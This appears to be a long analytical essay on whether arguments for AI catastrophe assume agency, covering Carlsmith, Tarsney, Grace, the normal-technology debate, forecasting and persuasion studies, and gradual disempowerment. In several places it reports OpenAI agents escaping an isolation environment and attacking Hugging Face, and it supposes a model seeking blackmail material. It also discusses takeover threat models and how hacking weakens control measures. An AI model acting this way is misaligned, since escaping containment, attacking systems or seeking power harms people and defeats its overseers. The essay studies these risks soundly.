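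Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, question whether rational agents have to preserve their goals. It is irrational to have a goal and not take the means to achieve it. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent is never failing to pursue a goal it has at the time. This is a serious objection to claims about what rationality requires. It matters less for predicting what Häggström's machine will do, because a machine that always chooses the action leading to the most paperclips will still rarely choose to abandon the goal of making them.

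Dung offers some evidence from real systems that intelligence and goals are independent. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make a system very good at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could produce a system that can do many kinds of complex tasks. He also assumes that these systems have goals in much the same sense as a superintelligence would, and notes that his reasoning may not apply to systems trained only to imitate correct answers. His evidence therefore concerns which goals an AI might have, if it has any.

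### Flexible intelligence and rigid goals

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a practical reason to doubt that a very intelligent machine could be devoted to a single goal. The real world has too many possibilities for anyone to evaluate them all by one standard. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Heylighen argues that people cope because they have many values, some of them conflicting, which direct their attention to what is relevant.

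He thinks language models cope in a similar way, using values learned from human writing. He expects that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

Heylighen's numbers show that a machine can't check every possibility, but not that it can't pursue a single goal. Chess programs pursue only checkmate, and they beat every human while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games. Heylighen also argues that a machine could never list all the obstacles to making paperclips, which might include termites, sunspots and nesting birds. But it could be dangerous without a complete list, because the only obstacle it needs to identify might be that people could switch it off.

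A machine with many values could also seek power, since money and influence help people whose aims conflict. Heylighen attributes the human desire for power to natural selection, which hasn't shaped AI. A language model gets its goals from its users and would do nothing to restore its electricity after an outage. This is a good reason not to assume that a capable machine will have an animal's drive to survive.

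However, instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a drive, or on where an agent's goal came from. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, though he expects safety training to prevent this. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also apparently trying to pass a test, a goal that came from outside.

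Guan's thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, goes further and makes motivation part of intelligence. Guan points out that people can do well without intelligence, as when a homeowner makes a lot of money because local house prices happen to rise, and proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt. A machine rigidly devoted to paperclips would probably not count as intelligent, and neither would a machine with no motivations, however many problems it could solve. This definition therefore builds in something close to agency more openly than Bostrom's does.

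## Agency as a separate premise, 2021 to 2026

Guan builds something like agency into the meaning of "intelligence", but Joseph Carlsmith deliberately keeps it out. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he released in 2021 while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, "more intelligent than humans" means only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He says in a footnote that he doesn't mean "optimization power" or "achieving objectives", and that readers who dislike the word "intelligence" can use the list of abilities instead.

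His argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to achieve them, and acts on the resulting plans.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model of the world is good enough to show it what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

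Carlsmith calls a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness an APS system. AlphaGo is an agentic planner, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it chooses its words to promote some objective.

Separating the properties answers the bluntest version of the charge, because a critic can accept that AI will have advanced capability and still deny that it will plan. It also makes it harder to equivocate by treating evidence for one property as evidence for another. But Carlsmith then has to argue that people will build systems with all three.

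He makes this easier by requiring only modest agency. An APS system need not maximize expected utility, have long-term objectives, or pursue anything before someone gives it a task. But power is of little use to a system that plans for ten minutes at a user's request, so requiring weaker agency here leaves him more to prove later.

### Why expect systems that plan

Carlsmith's main reason is that planning is useful. People want to run profitable companies, carry out experiments and win wars, often in unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. A system that can predict the results of its actions and choose accordingly has a great advantage in such work. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

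He also thinks planners may be the cheapest systems to develop. A company that wants to automate a thousand jobs, most with little training data, might do best to train one general planner and adapt it to each job, even if many of the jobs don't require planning. Finally, a network trained to predict text might learn to plan because planning improves its predictions, and its developers might not notice.

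All of this counts as an "incentive" in Carlsmith's sense. He says that if people will pay for tables and the cheapest material is flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

He is cautious about these reasons. Translation doesn't seem to require agentic planning, and he considers the record of predictions that AI will need the same abilities as humans "quite poor". He found it unclear, for example, whether the program that played StarCraft well was doing the high-level planning that people might have expected the game to require. If APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done, he would find this "a substantial source of comfort".

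Several systems that divide the work among them could still have agency as a group. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides them into tasks. Together the four do agentic planning to increase the company's earnings, though none of them is trying to do that by itself. By this standard, some of Drexler's collections of services would be agents too, though a person could take over one part as a check on the rest.

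### The six premises

Carlsmith gives each step of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true. The company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters, 2023 |
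|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| 4. Some will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
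| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The result is about 5%, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10% in May 2022. He considers all the figures tentative. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

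The second premise is the closest to the dispute about agency, and changing its probability shows how much the total depends on it. If strong incentives were certain, the total would be 65% × 100% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 6.4%. That is little more than one percentage point above Carlsmith's total, but only because he already gave the premise 80%. Halving his figure to 40% would reduce the total to about 2.6%, and a critic who gave the premise 10% and accepted his other figures would get about 0.6%.

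These sums are rough because they hold the other premises fixed, and the later ones are conditional on strong incentives. In an appendix, Carlsmith leaves out the second premise and lowers the third from 40% to 35%, since a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying if there is no strong incentive to build it. The two figures are consistent only if the third premise has about a 15% chance without strong incentives (80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%). So some risk would remain without them, and Carlsmith mentions that people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity. Weaker incentives could also make the later steps less likely, because people would be less willing to deploy systems they don't trust.

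Carlsmith's 80% is the probability that there will be incentives to build systems with strategic awareness as well as planning, supposing that people can build them. So it also isn't his probability that advanced AI will be agentic. Every premise in his argument involves agency, because every premise is about APS systems.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the incentives, yet they put the overall risk at 1%. They doubted that power-seeking would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that it would end human control. Their answers show that someone can accept the premise about agents and still think catastrophe very unlikely, though they aren't strong evidence that AI will be agentic.

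### What the economic reply concedes

People who expect AI agents because companies will profit from them concede that agency doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligence", since otherwise they wouldn't need to discuss profits. Tarsney (2025) writes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that it is "not at all obvious" that a sufficiently capable AI system must be agentic, but he thinks we will probably choose to create increasingly agentic ones. The first of the five core claims in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) is that humans will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals.

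Critics can reasonably call this a major concession. If agents are one kind of product among several, governments can restrict them and still allow other superintelligent systems, which would be impossible if every highly intelligent machine were an agent. People sometimes hold back from technologies they have incentives to use. Carlsmith notes that we avoid cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons, and that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have.

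A defender can answer that the concession barely weakens the argument. We can predict that a new city will have cars without defining a city as a place with cars, and learning that a city without cars is possible wouldn't make us less confident. Carlsmith's forecast already includes some chance that there won't be strong incentives to build agents, and treating those incentives as certain barely changes it. A choice can also be very hard to prevent if thousands of companies each gain by making it.

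Others may hold that the most difficult tasks require agency. Carlsmith comes close to this view when he writes that AI without agentic planning would seem "severely restricted" in what it could do. If he is right, capability and agency are connected because of what hard tasks require, not by definition, and banning agents would mean giving up some of the most valuable uses of AI. OpenAI's fluid-flow proof fits this view, but the agents didn't need goals that lasted beyond the task to find it. The need for planning on hard tasks is therefore a stronger reason to expect agents of some kind than to expect lasting goals.

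The economic reply concedes the conceptual point, but this does little to weaken an argument like Carlsmith's, which never relied on denying it. The concession matters more for what people can do about the risk than for how large the risk is. How much they can do also depends on which of his reasons for expecting agents is correct. A rule against building agents could work if companies build them because they are useful, but if planning emerges as a by-product of training, a company might break the rule without knowing it.

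### How much agency is enough

A separate premise about agency can still leave unclear how goal-directed the AI would be. Grace gives three reasons why people expect goal-directed AI: it would be economically valuable, training might produce it by accident, and systems with some goals might make themselves more coherent. She doubts that any of these pressures would produce a machine that tries to control everything.

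Grace describes a range of thermostats. The simplest turns the heating on and off, and a better one also opens the windows. The one at the far end takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including rebuilding the house, paying for research and creating a vast mining empire. She calls anything that pushes toward a goal without being a perfect maximizer a "pseudo-agent". Every real system is one, including every human, because perfect maximizing takes too much calculation, so the question is how far along the range AI will go.

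The economic reason for building agents might favour stopping well short of the mining empire. Customers want systems that can work out how to achieve an objective, but without nasty surprises. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. If the catastrophe argument is right about how dangerous single-minded maximizers are, milder versions should cause milder trouble, which gives buyers a reason to avoid them. She accepts that the market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

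She has similar doubts about training, as her household robot made of reflexes illustrates. She accepts that there is some pressure towards coherence but questions where it leads. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, so it decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

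Grace concludes that pressures toward agency, whose strength is unknown, would have to push AI past a threshold that is also unknown. She imagines a future in which some AI systems run Walmart and others direct traffic. The Walmart system behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts sales and plans strategy, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to control customers' brains, because that isn't part of the pattern it learned.

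This fits much of what agents do in 2026, such as writing code and improving test scores. She also pictured most demand being for systems that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about, which fits less well now that companies sell agents on a large scale. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also did something well outside the normal pattern of taking a test. So serious harm may take less than her mining empire suggests, though it remains unclear how far such harm is from a catastrophe.

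### From agents to power

Even if people build agents with lasting goals, those agents may not seek power over humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the third claim, and Thorstad finds that the usual arguments don't establish it.

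One of the examples Thorstad criticises is Stuart Russell's, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, and it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than Russell's imagined system does, but weaker evidence of how an agent will act, because the model was only answering a question. The model behind the Hugging Face attack could probably have explained why the attack was wrong. But Thorstad is right that every known case of an AI pursuing an unintended goal falls far short of trying to disempower humanity.

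Tarsney tries to make the connection between agency and power precise. He represents an agent's position by the gambles it can choose from, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent has more power if it has a wider range of gambles. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, he then asks what it would do if its goals were chosen at random.

In the simplest case, one position offers every gamble that another offers and some extra ones. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the first position. The choice between staying on and being switched off is usually of this kind. A machine that is off can no longer affect what happens. If it stays on, it can get roughly the same result by doing nothing, but it can also do other things.

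Real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others, and then the theory may predict nothing. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have either of two powers. A veto would let it rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. A boost would let it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The better choice depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

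| Agent | Chance of a satisfactory outcome with the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by any of three outcomes | 100% | 83% |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

We can't say which of these powers a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about how it got its goals. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can avoid this problem by ranking every pair of positions.

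The problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility could not be in a better position, whatever it wants. Tarsney concludes that the idea of convergent power-seeking is partly true, but that we may learn little from it about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have limited control and seeking more is risky.

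His proofs explicitly assume agency. Every agent in them maximizes expected utility. He calls this assumption substantive and doubts that coherence arguments justify it. He excludes systems that value all outcomes equally, because they have no goals, and leaves aside agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. The results therefore support step 4 of the five-step argument, that most goals reward gaining power, but not step 3, that a highly intelligent AI will have goals.

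Carlsmith now accepts that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he divides its conditions into three groups. The AI must be the right kind of agent, with behaviour that comes from its plans and enough consistency to carry them out. It must care about results far enough in the future for power to be useful. Seeking power must also look better to it than its best alternative, given its chance of success, what would happen if it failed, and anything it would dislike doing along the way.

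He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of the conditions in the first two groups. The time horizon is harder to judge, since many useful tasks are short but some, such as managing a retirement portfolio, are not. He also expects that systems that fail some of these conditions can do a lot of useful work.

Carlsmith is least sure about the third group. Like Tarsney, he thinks the prediction is strongest for an AI that could take over the world easily, because it would risk little by trying and could probably find a method it didn't mind using. He considers it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would be in this position if AI improved very quickly. But by the time that agent arrived, slightly weaker AI systems would already be guarding computers and watching for trouble, and people would depend on those systems not to seek power themselves.

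## The normal-technology essay and its critics, 2025 to 2026

Carlsmith is most afraid of an AI that could take over easily, and how easy that would be depends partly on how much control people give AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made how much control to give AI their main question in "AI as Normal Technology", their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades.

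Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from people before modern technology, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. A very capable AI can likewise have little power. An AI that could run a bank perfectly has no power over the bank until someone gives it access to the accounts or it breaks in.

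Power is also different from agency. An idle system in a laboratory lacks agency if it isn't trying to do anything, and it lacks power if nobody has connected it to anything. A prisoner with an escape plan but no way out of the cell has agency but very little power.

### The step from capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor break the fear of losing control into two steps, from growing capability to growing power and from growing power to loss of control. They accept that AI's capability will probably increase indefinitely. In their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, meaning ensuring that a powerful system doesn't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming that powerful.

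"AI as Normal Technology" borrows most of its controls from other kinds of engineering. Suppose a company uses AI to pay its suppliers. Under the rule of "least privilege", the AI can pay approved suppliers but can't add new ones. A circuit breaker halts all payments if the daily total is unusually high. The bank holds each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it, and a simpler program compares payments with invoices. These controls don't depend on what the AI wants, or on whether it wants anything.

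Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose that a person approve every action, because they expect that the person would either approve actions without checking them or slow the system so much that a less safe competitor would win. Programmers who approved nearly all of Claude's requests came close to the first outcome.

Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will mostly favour good control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because a social harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than a crash is to a car. A gradual loss of control might be hard to trace too, in which case the market would do little to prevent it.

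### How far the essay makes the charge

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that arguments for catastrophe assume agency. They do complain that much of the founding literature on superintelligence uses "intelligence" imprecisely, by which they mean that it confuses capability with power. When they discuss intelligence and misalignment, they don't object to defining intelligence as the achievement of goals.

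"AI as Normal Technology" rejects the notion of AI as "an agent in determining its future." This is an objection to technological determinism, the idea that a technology develops by its own logic whatever society does. It is separate from the charge that arguments for catastrophe assume agency by defining intelligence as goal achievement, because people could shape AI's future even if every AI system were an agent.

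Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to saying that arguments for catastrophe assume agency when they write that worries about misalignment often presume that AI will make high-stakes decisions without human oversight. But that assumption is about how closely people supervise AI, not whether it has goals. A car's fuel controller acts without supervision and has no goals beyond its task, while an agent with ambitious goals could work under constant supervision. So proving that advanced AI will have goals wouldn't answer them, because they could reply that an AI with bad goals can't do much harm without power.

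The normal-technology essay challenges the assumption that anyone would put a paperclip maximizer in charge of anything important, but not the assumption that it would have a goal. In the essay's example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. The essay argues that a system this literal-minded would fail long before it got control of a factory.

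That argument is a good answer to the fear of a clumsy machine, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well until it has power, because it would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals. How reassuring this is depends on how well developers can interpret what they find.

In September 2025 they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which doesn't make the charge either. It restates their thesis as the claim that many limits on AI's power are outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that became twice as good at inventing drugs would still have to wait for the results of clinical trials.

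### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself until it is superintelligent. Its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that the essay's controls might work indefinitely if AI remained "minimally-intelligent and unagentic". Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume either limit. They expect capability to keep growing, and they discuss how to make agentic systems easier to supervise.

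They had also objected that intelligence is poorly defined and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. The AI Futures Project answers with a half-joking 2017 paper that "proves" no machine could be larger than a human. Its puzzles include whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight. We can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Similarly, we may not be able to say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

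This is a good reply to anyone who thinks "superintelligence" is meaningless, but it doesn't affect the distinction between capability and power. People could still control a system much more capable than they are.

The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about how fast people will hand over power. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, which suggested that organisations adopt AI slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest adopters will determine the speed. It cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Grok's owners took it offline briefly, and millions of people went on using it to check facts. The group also cites a study in which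 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures are weak evidence of how much people rely on AI. In one survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Even those doctors made the final decision themselves, so the AI gave advice but had very little power.

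But the adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces, not the average doctor. AI companies are lightly regulated and already give agents a growing share of their research, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. The economy as a whole could adopt AI as slowly as they expect while a few organisations hand a great deal of power to it.

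A capable agent might also take power that nobody gave it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from an environment meant to isolate them. Least privilege works only if the AI can't break the software that enforces it, so as AI gets better at hacking, one of the main barriers between capability and power weakens. Access to one company's systems is still far from control of a country, and AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

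In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, which limits the protection slow adoption can offer. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The same should be true of an agent that breaks in on its own initiative.

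The two groups also disagree about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects it to produce AI capable enough to get past most barriers, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think the barriers outside AI systems would remain, but they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reply mostly failed to engage with their argument, though they were working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what they agreed on.

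### The prediction about forecasting

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's two testable predictions is that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that much of the error in such forecasts cannot be eliminated because the events are partly random, and that the best humans are already close to the limit of accuracy.

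The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, illustrates such a limit. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning given all the available information, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 on such questions, and one who says 80% will average 0.22. No amount of intelligence can bring the average below 0.21 without new information, such as better polls.

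The AI Futures Project agreed that there must be a limit to forecasting ability but saw no reason to put it at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have put it at the level of professional pundits, whom superforecasters later surpassed.

AI has since caught up quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero would mean they did equally well.

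| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is so small that chance could easily explain it. Individual professionals still took the top four places.

Other comparisons give similar results. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that in spring 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on questions from prediction markets, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on such questions. However, the human forecasts date from 2024. In Good Judgment's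 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters also object that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sports and finance, where AI benefits from having more data.

The Metaculus Cup is closer to the original prediction, since its questions include who will win an election and whether one country will attack another. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time. Luck plays a large part in any one cup, so one win doesn't establish that AI is meaningfully better.

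The prediction has therefore held so far, but only just. We would expect equal performance if humans are near the limit, but also if AI is passing the human level on its way up. Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI Futures reply, calls the prediction a "great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) and expects a decisive answer within two years.

Even if AI clearly beat humans at forecasting, that wouldn't by itself give it power, because a forecast has no effect until someone acts on it. To plan, an agent also has to predict what would happen if it did one thing instead of another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions of this kind.

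Forecasting can make money, though, and money is a form of power. One company founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He said it couldn't do the same again because it had already taken the easy money there. Here capability did lead to power, but the size of the market limited how much, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and the profit went to the AI's owner.

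### The prediction about persuasion

The other prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This matters for control because supervisors and auditors help keep a capable AI from gaining power, and an AI that could persuade them to give it more access wouldn't need to break in.

AI has already beaten trained humans at persuasion of a different kind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and elite debaters, including four world champions, argue by text for positions on British policy. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had studied and practised against it.

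The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it produced 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. This counts against the essay's claim that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas outside games like chess. It also suggests that a supervisor could limit how much an AI writes as a form of control.

However, people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed donations as a test because people often give voluntarily. We also can't infer one kind of persuasion from another. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI's effects on people's attitudes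 did not correlate with its effects on their behaviour, such as signing petitions.

The closest thing to a test of self-interest is an experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct quiz answers while a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to influence them by chat. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, so the gap of about ten percentage points is more informative than either figure. Claude, unlike the humans, became less persuasive as the questions went on.

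This doesn't refute the prediction, because the human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training. The quiz takers also didn't know they were acting against their interests, since they wanted the right answer and believed a bad argument for the wrong one. But an AI seeking more access might need only this kind of mistake. A supervisor who is unwilling to do anything harmful may still approve a request they wrongly believe is safe.

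These experiments show that persuasive ability doesn't require a goal that lasts beyond the conversation. The researchers decided what the AI should argue for, so they directed the extra influence. None of the experiments shows that an AI can persuade a trained auditor who expects deception.

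## Which catastrophes follow from capability alone, 2019 to 2026

In the persuasion experiments, the AI argued for whatever the researchers chose. A fraudster or a dictator could direct it in the same way and do great harm, even if the AI had no goals of its own. So someone who fears an AI catastrophe doesn't have to win the dispute about agency. They can drop the premise that AI will have goals and check which of their conclusions still follow. The charge of assuming agency doesn't apply to this capability-only restatement.

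Drexler argued in 2019 that AI services needn't be agents, but he also devoted a section of his report to how they could go wrong. One danger he lists is agents, which people might build or which might emerge from connected services. The others require only capable services and people to use them. Bad actors could use AI services to do more harm. A service that helps one person could threaten another's job, business, privacy or military security. Companies could also sell services that harm the people who enjoy them, as some already do by making games more addictive.

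Many of these harms would fall far short of a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls a risk catastrophic if it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. A restated argument for AI catastrophe has to show that harm could reach one of these levels without relying on the AI's goals.

### People who want to do harm

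Misuse has the simplest capability-only argument. Some people would like to kill on a huge scale, but most of them don't know how. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that AI could let one determined person do what used to take a team of experts. Suppose 1,000 people would release a deadly pathogen if they could, but only one of them has the skill. If AI raises that number to 100, there are 100 times as many attackers, even though nobody's intentions have changed. This argument still assumes agents with goals, but the agents are people, so the assumption is uncontroversial.

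Hacking is another example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that AI-written malware could cripple a country's financial system or critical infrastructure. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test, but a criminal could use the same skill against a hospital or a power company.

One safeguard is to reduce the capability itself, for instance by leaving material about cyberattacks out of a model's training data. This works whatever goals the model has, and it doesn't rely on the model refusing a criminal's request, which is an advantage when people can download and alter the model.

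A model might still pick up much of the skill by learning to program, which its developers would not want to prevent. A capable group could also train a downloaded copy on the missing material.

Breaking into a company's systems is far from causing a catastrophe. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and Drexler expected AI services to help detect bad actors as well as empower them. The misuse argument therefore depends on attackers gaining more than defenders, at least for long enough to do enormous damage. That is plausible for a pathogen, which can spread faster than people can make a vaccine, but it doesn't follow from capability alone.

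### Obedient AI and concentrated power

Governments need soldiers and police officers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. A would-be dictator could use AI to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need human agents, who come from the population they are supposed to control. Automated forces would have no personal ties to that population. AI could also watch people closely enough to stop a protest before it began.

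This danger increases if AI has no goals of its own. An AI with its own goals might turn on its owner, but one that reliably follows orders would give a small group the loyalty that no human army can guarantee. Solving misalignment would not prevent this and might make it easier.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe. To establish one, a group would need control of the most capable systems before its rivals had similar ones, and enough automated force to defeat resistance. It would also need to do without the people who run power stations and repair the machines, since they could strike. AI capable of advising a coup might arrive long before robots that could do all this work.

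### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes another route, in which nobody has to plan a coup and no AI has to seek power. It depends on institutions that stop needing people:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work.
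3. Organisations that keep relying on people lose out to those that don't.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
5. Each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist.
6. Eventually people can't command enough resources or influence to protect their interests, and perhaps not enough to survive.

Most people have money because someone needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI takes over the work, a smaller share of income will go to people, and businesses will have less reason to make what people want. AI companies might also outbid people for land and energy. Food could then become unaffordable for many people, even in a very rich economy.

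States depend on people in a similar way. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on human work, a general strike that halves that work cuts its revenue by 40%. If automation has reduced the share to 10%, the same strike cuts revenue by only 5%, so the government can ignore the strikers much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments often depend less on their citizens' cooperation.

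Their argument about culture is that harmful ideas have usually had a natural limit, because an idea that destroyed its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that produce and spread ideas among themselves could remove that limit. This is more speculative than the argument about taxes, since people would still choose much of what they read and watch. Drexler's seductive services also fit into this larger argument. Millions of people who prefer addictive AI companions to politics would find it harder to notice or resist a loss of influence elsewhere, even though such a companion isn't itself a catastrophe.

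The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people depend on the state just as the state was ceasing to depend on them. The payments might continue for generations, but people would have little leverage if a government decided to end or reduce them. This is a good point about power, but it doesn't show that governments would cut the payments. Pensioners in many countries depend on the state and still have considerable influence because they vote. The argument therefore holds only if votes also lose their influence, for instance because AI systems draft laws that elected politicians no longer understand.

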